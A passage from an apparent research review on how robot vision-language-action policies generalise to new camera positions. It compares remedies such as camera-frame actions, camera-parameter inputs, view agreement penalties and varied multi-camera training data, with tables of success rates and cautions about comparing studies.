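| Paired views | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Paired views and agreement | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Agreement between mismatched moments | 50.8% | 25.8% |

The last row shows that the penalty works only if the two images show the same moment. Otherwise it pushes the policy towards the same action in every situation.

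In the real-robot test, Huang and colleagues recorded demonstrations with three cameras at once, then trained one policy with the penalty and one without it. From the training positions, the policy with the penalty succeeded in 79 of 90 trials and the other in 80. From three new positions, the policy with the penalty succeeded in 67 of 90 trials and the other in 48. This is unusually clear evidence of transfer because the penalty improved performance only from the new positions.

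When Huang and colleagues trained on a restricted range of camera positions, the penalty helped with larger sideways rotations, distances and turns than training had covered, but it reduced success from a higher camera angle. With this restricted training, it also reduced success from the usual camera.

Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, apply the idea to the policy's internal features. They train the policy to produce similar features for images of the same state and dissimilar features for images of different states. The images can come from static scenes, so they are easier to collect than demonstrations. Averaged over new views, lighting and distractors, success was about 40% higher than with behaviour cloning. They used a smaller policy, not a vision-language-action model, and tested each method 20 times. Huang and colleagues tried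 matching features in π0.5 and found no reliable gain, so the approach may not carry over to larger models.

### Comparing the remedies

Each row of this table compares a remedy with the same kind of policy without it, under new or varied camera positions.

| Remedy | What it must know when the policy runs | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-frame actions (Zhang and colleagues) | Camera position and orientation | Real robot, 15 tasks | 41.3% | 54.0% |
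| Camera parameters as input (Jiang and colleagues) | Camera position, orientation and lens | SmolVLA, simulation | 31.3% | 43.1% |
| Redrawn images (Heo and colleagues) | The same, for both old and new cameras | π0.5, simulation | 69.9% | 94.5% |
| Predicted camera position (Li and colleagues) | Nothing | π0, simulation | 33.2% | 51.4% |
| Agreement between actions (Huang and colleagues) | Nothing | π0.5, simulation | 79.8% | 87.2% |

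The rows cannot be used to rank the remedies because the tests differ too much. For example, π0.5 without any remedy succeeded in 76.5% of camera tests in *Homeward*, 69.9% in Heo and colleagues' study, and 16.8% in Huang and colleagues' study. The first two studies kept the wrist camera, while the third masked it. Heo and colleagues also chose their own camera shifts. The baselines differ too, since Huang and colleagues' baseline had already trained on moved cameras, which leaves less room for improvement.

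In every row, the researchers tested their own method and chose the tasks and the size of the camera shifts. Nakura and colleagues' result for camera parameters shows that a gain can disappear in another group's policy. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, where camera positions are exact. In the real-robot tests with ten trials per task, one trial changes a task's score by ten points, so only the totals provide much evidence.

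Comparisons between published models are even weaker evidence about encodings. *X-World* (2026) notes that the models it compares differ in pretraining data and computing power. A model that performs better with moved cameras might have a better encoding, or might just have been trained on images from more cameras.

### More cameras instead of a new encoding

Varied training data can greatly improve success under moved cameras with no change to the encoding. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied conditions, and its success on the camera tests rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. In *ZimaBlue* (2026), training a newer model on LIBERO-Plus data raised success on these tests from 58.1% to 95.4%. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, paired views alone raised success from 16.8% to 79.8%, about nine tenths of the total improvement.

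These results show that π0.5 and similar models can learn to handle many camera positions, but they are weak evidence of how the models handle unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues drew their training cameras from the same range as the test cameras, and the camera varies in the LIBERO-Plus training data the same way it does in the benchmark. On the real robot, where training covered only three positions, the policy without the penalty fell from 89% to 53% at new positions.

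Broad pretraining has not provided the same protection. *ZimaBlue* describes a model pretrained on a large amount of video. Before any training on varied LIBERO scenes, the model's reported success rate was 86.7% over all LIBERO-Plus changes, but only 58.1% with moved cameras. The paper attributes the difference to too little variety in the pretraining data. Models vary widely, however, and *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 77.2% with moved cameras for a model fine-tuned only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary behaviour cloning improved little on new views when they added data from DROID, which shows each moment from only two external cameras. The same data helped much more when training also rewarded matching features.

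Training on more views can also improve a policy for reasons unrelated to camera movement. *Beyond Viewpoint Generalization* (2026) found that demonstrations from several views raised success even in unchanged scenes. They continued to help after extra single-view data had stopped making much difference. Moderate changes of view helped more than very large ones.

Two studies varied the number of training cameras, with and without a change to the encoding. Jiang and colleagues found that policies that were not given camera parameters needed several times as many cameras to reach the same success rate. With many cameras, the parameters still helped, but only slightly, which suggests that data from more cameras can largely replace the change to the encoding.

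Li and colleagues found the opposite trend over a smaller range.

| Spacing of training views | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 16.8% | 21.2% | 4.4 points |
| 30° | 25.5% | 34.0% | 8.5 points |
| 15° | 33.2% | 51.4% | 18.2 points |

Ordinary π0 with views 15 degrees apart did about as well as CamVLA with views 30 degrees apart, so the new encoding helped about as much as doubling the number of views. But its advantage grew as views were added, partly because CamVLA estimated the camera's orientation more accurately when the views were closer together. The advantage still grew, from 9.5 points to 19.1, when CamVLA used the true camera position and orientation, so better estimates explain only part of the growth. Even the closest spacing used only 13 views, and the advantage might still shrink with many more.
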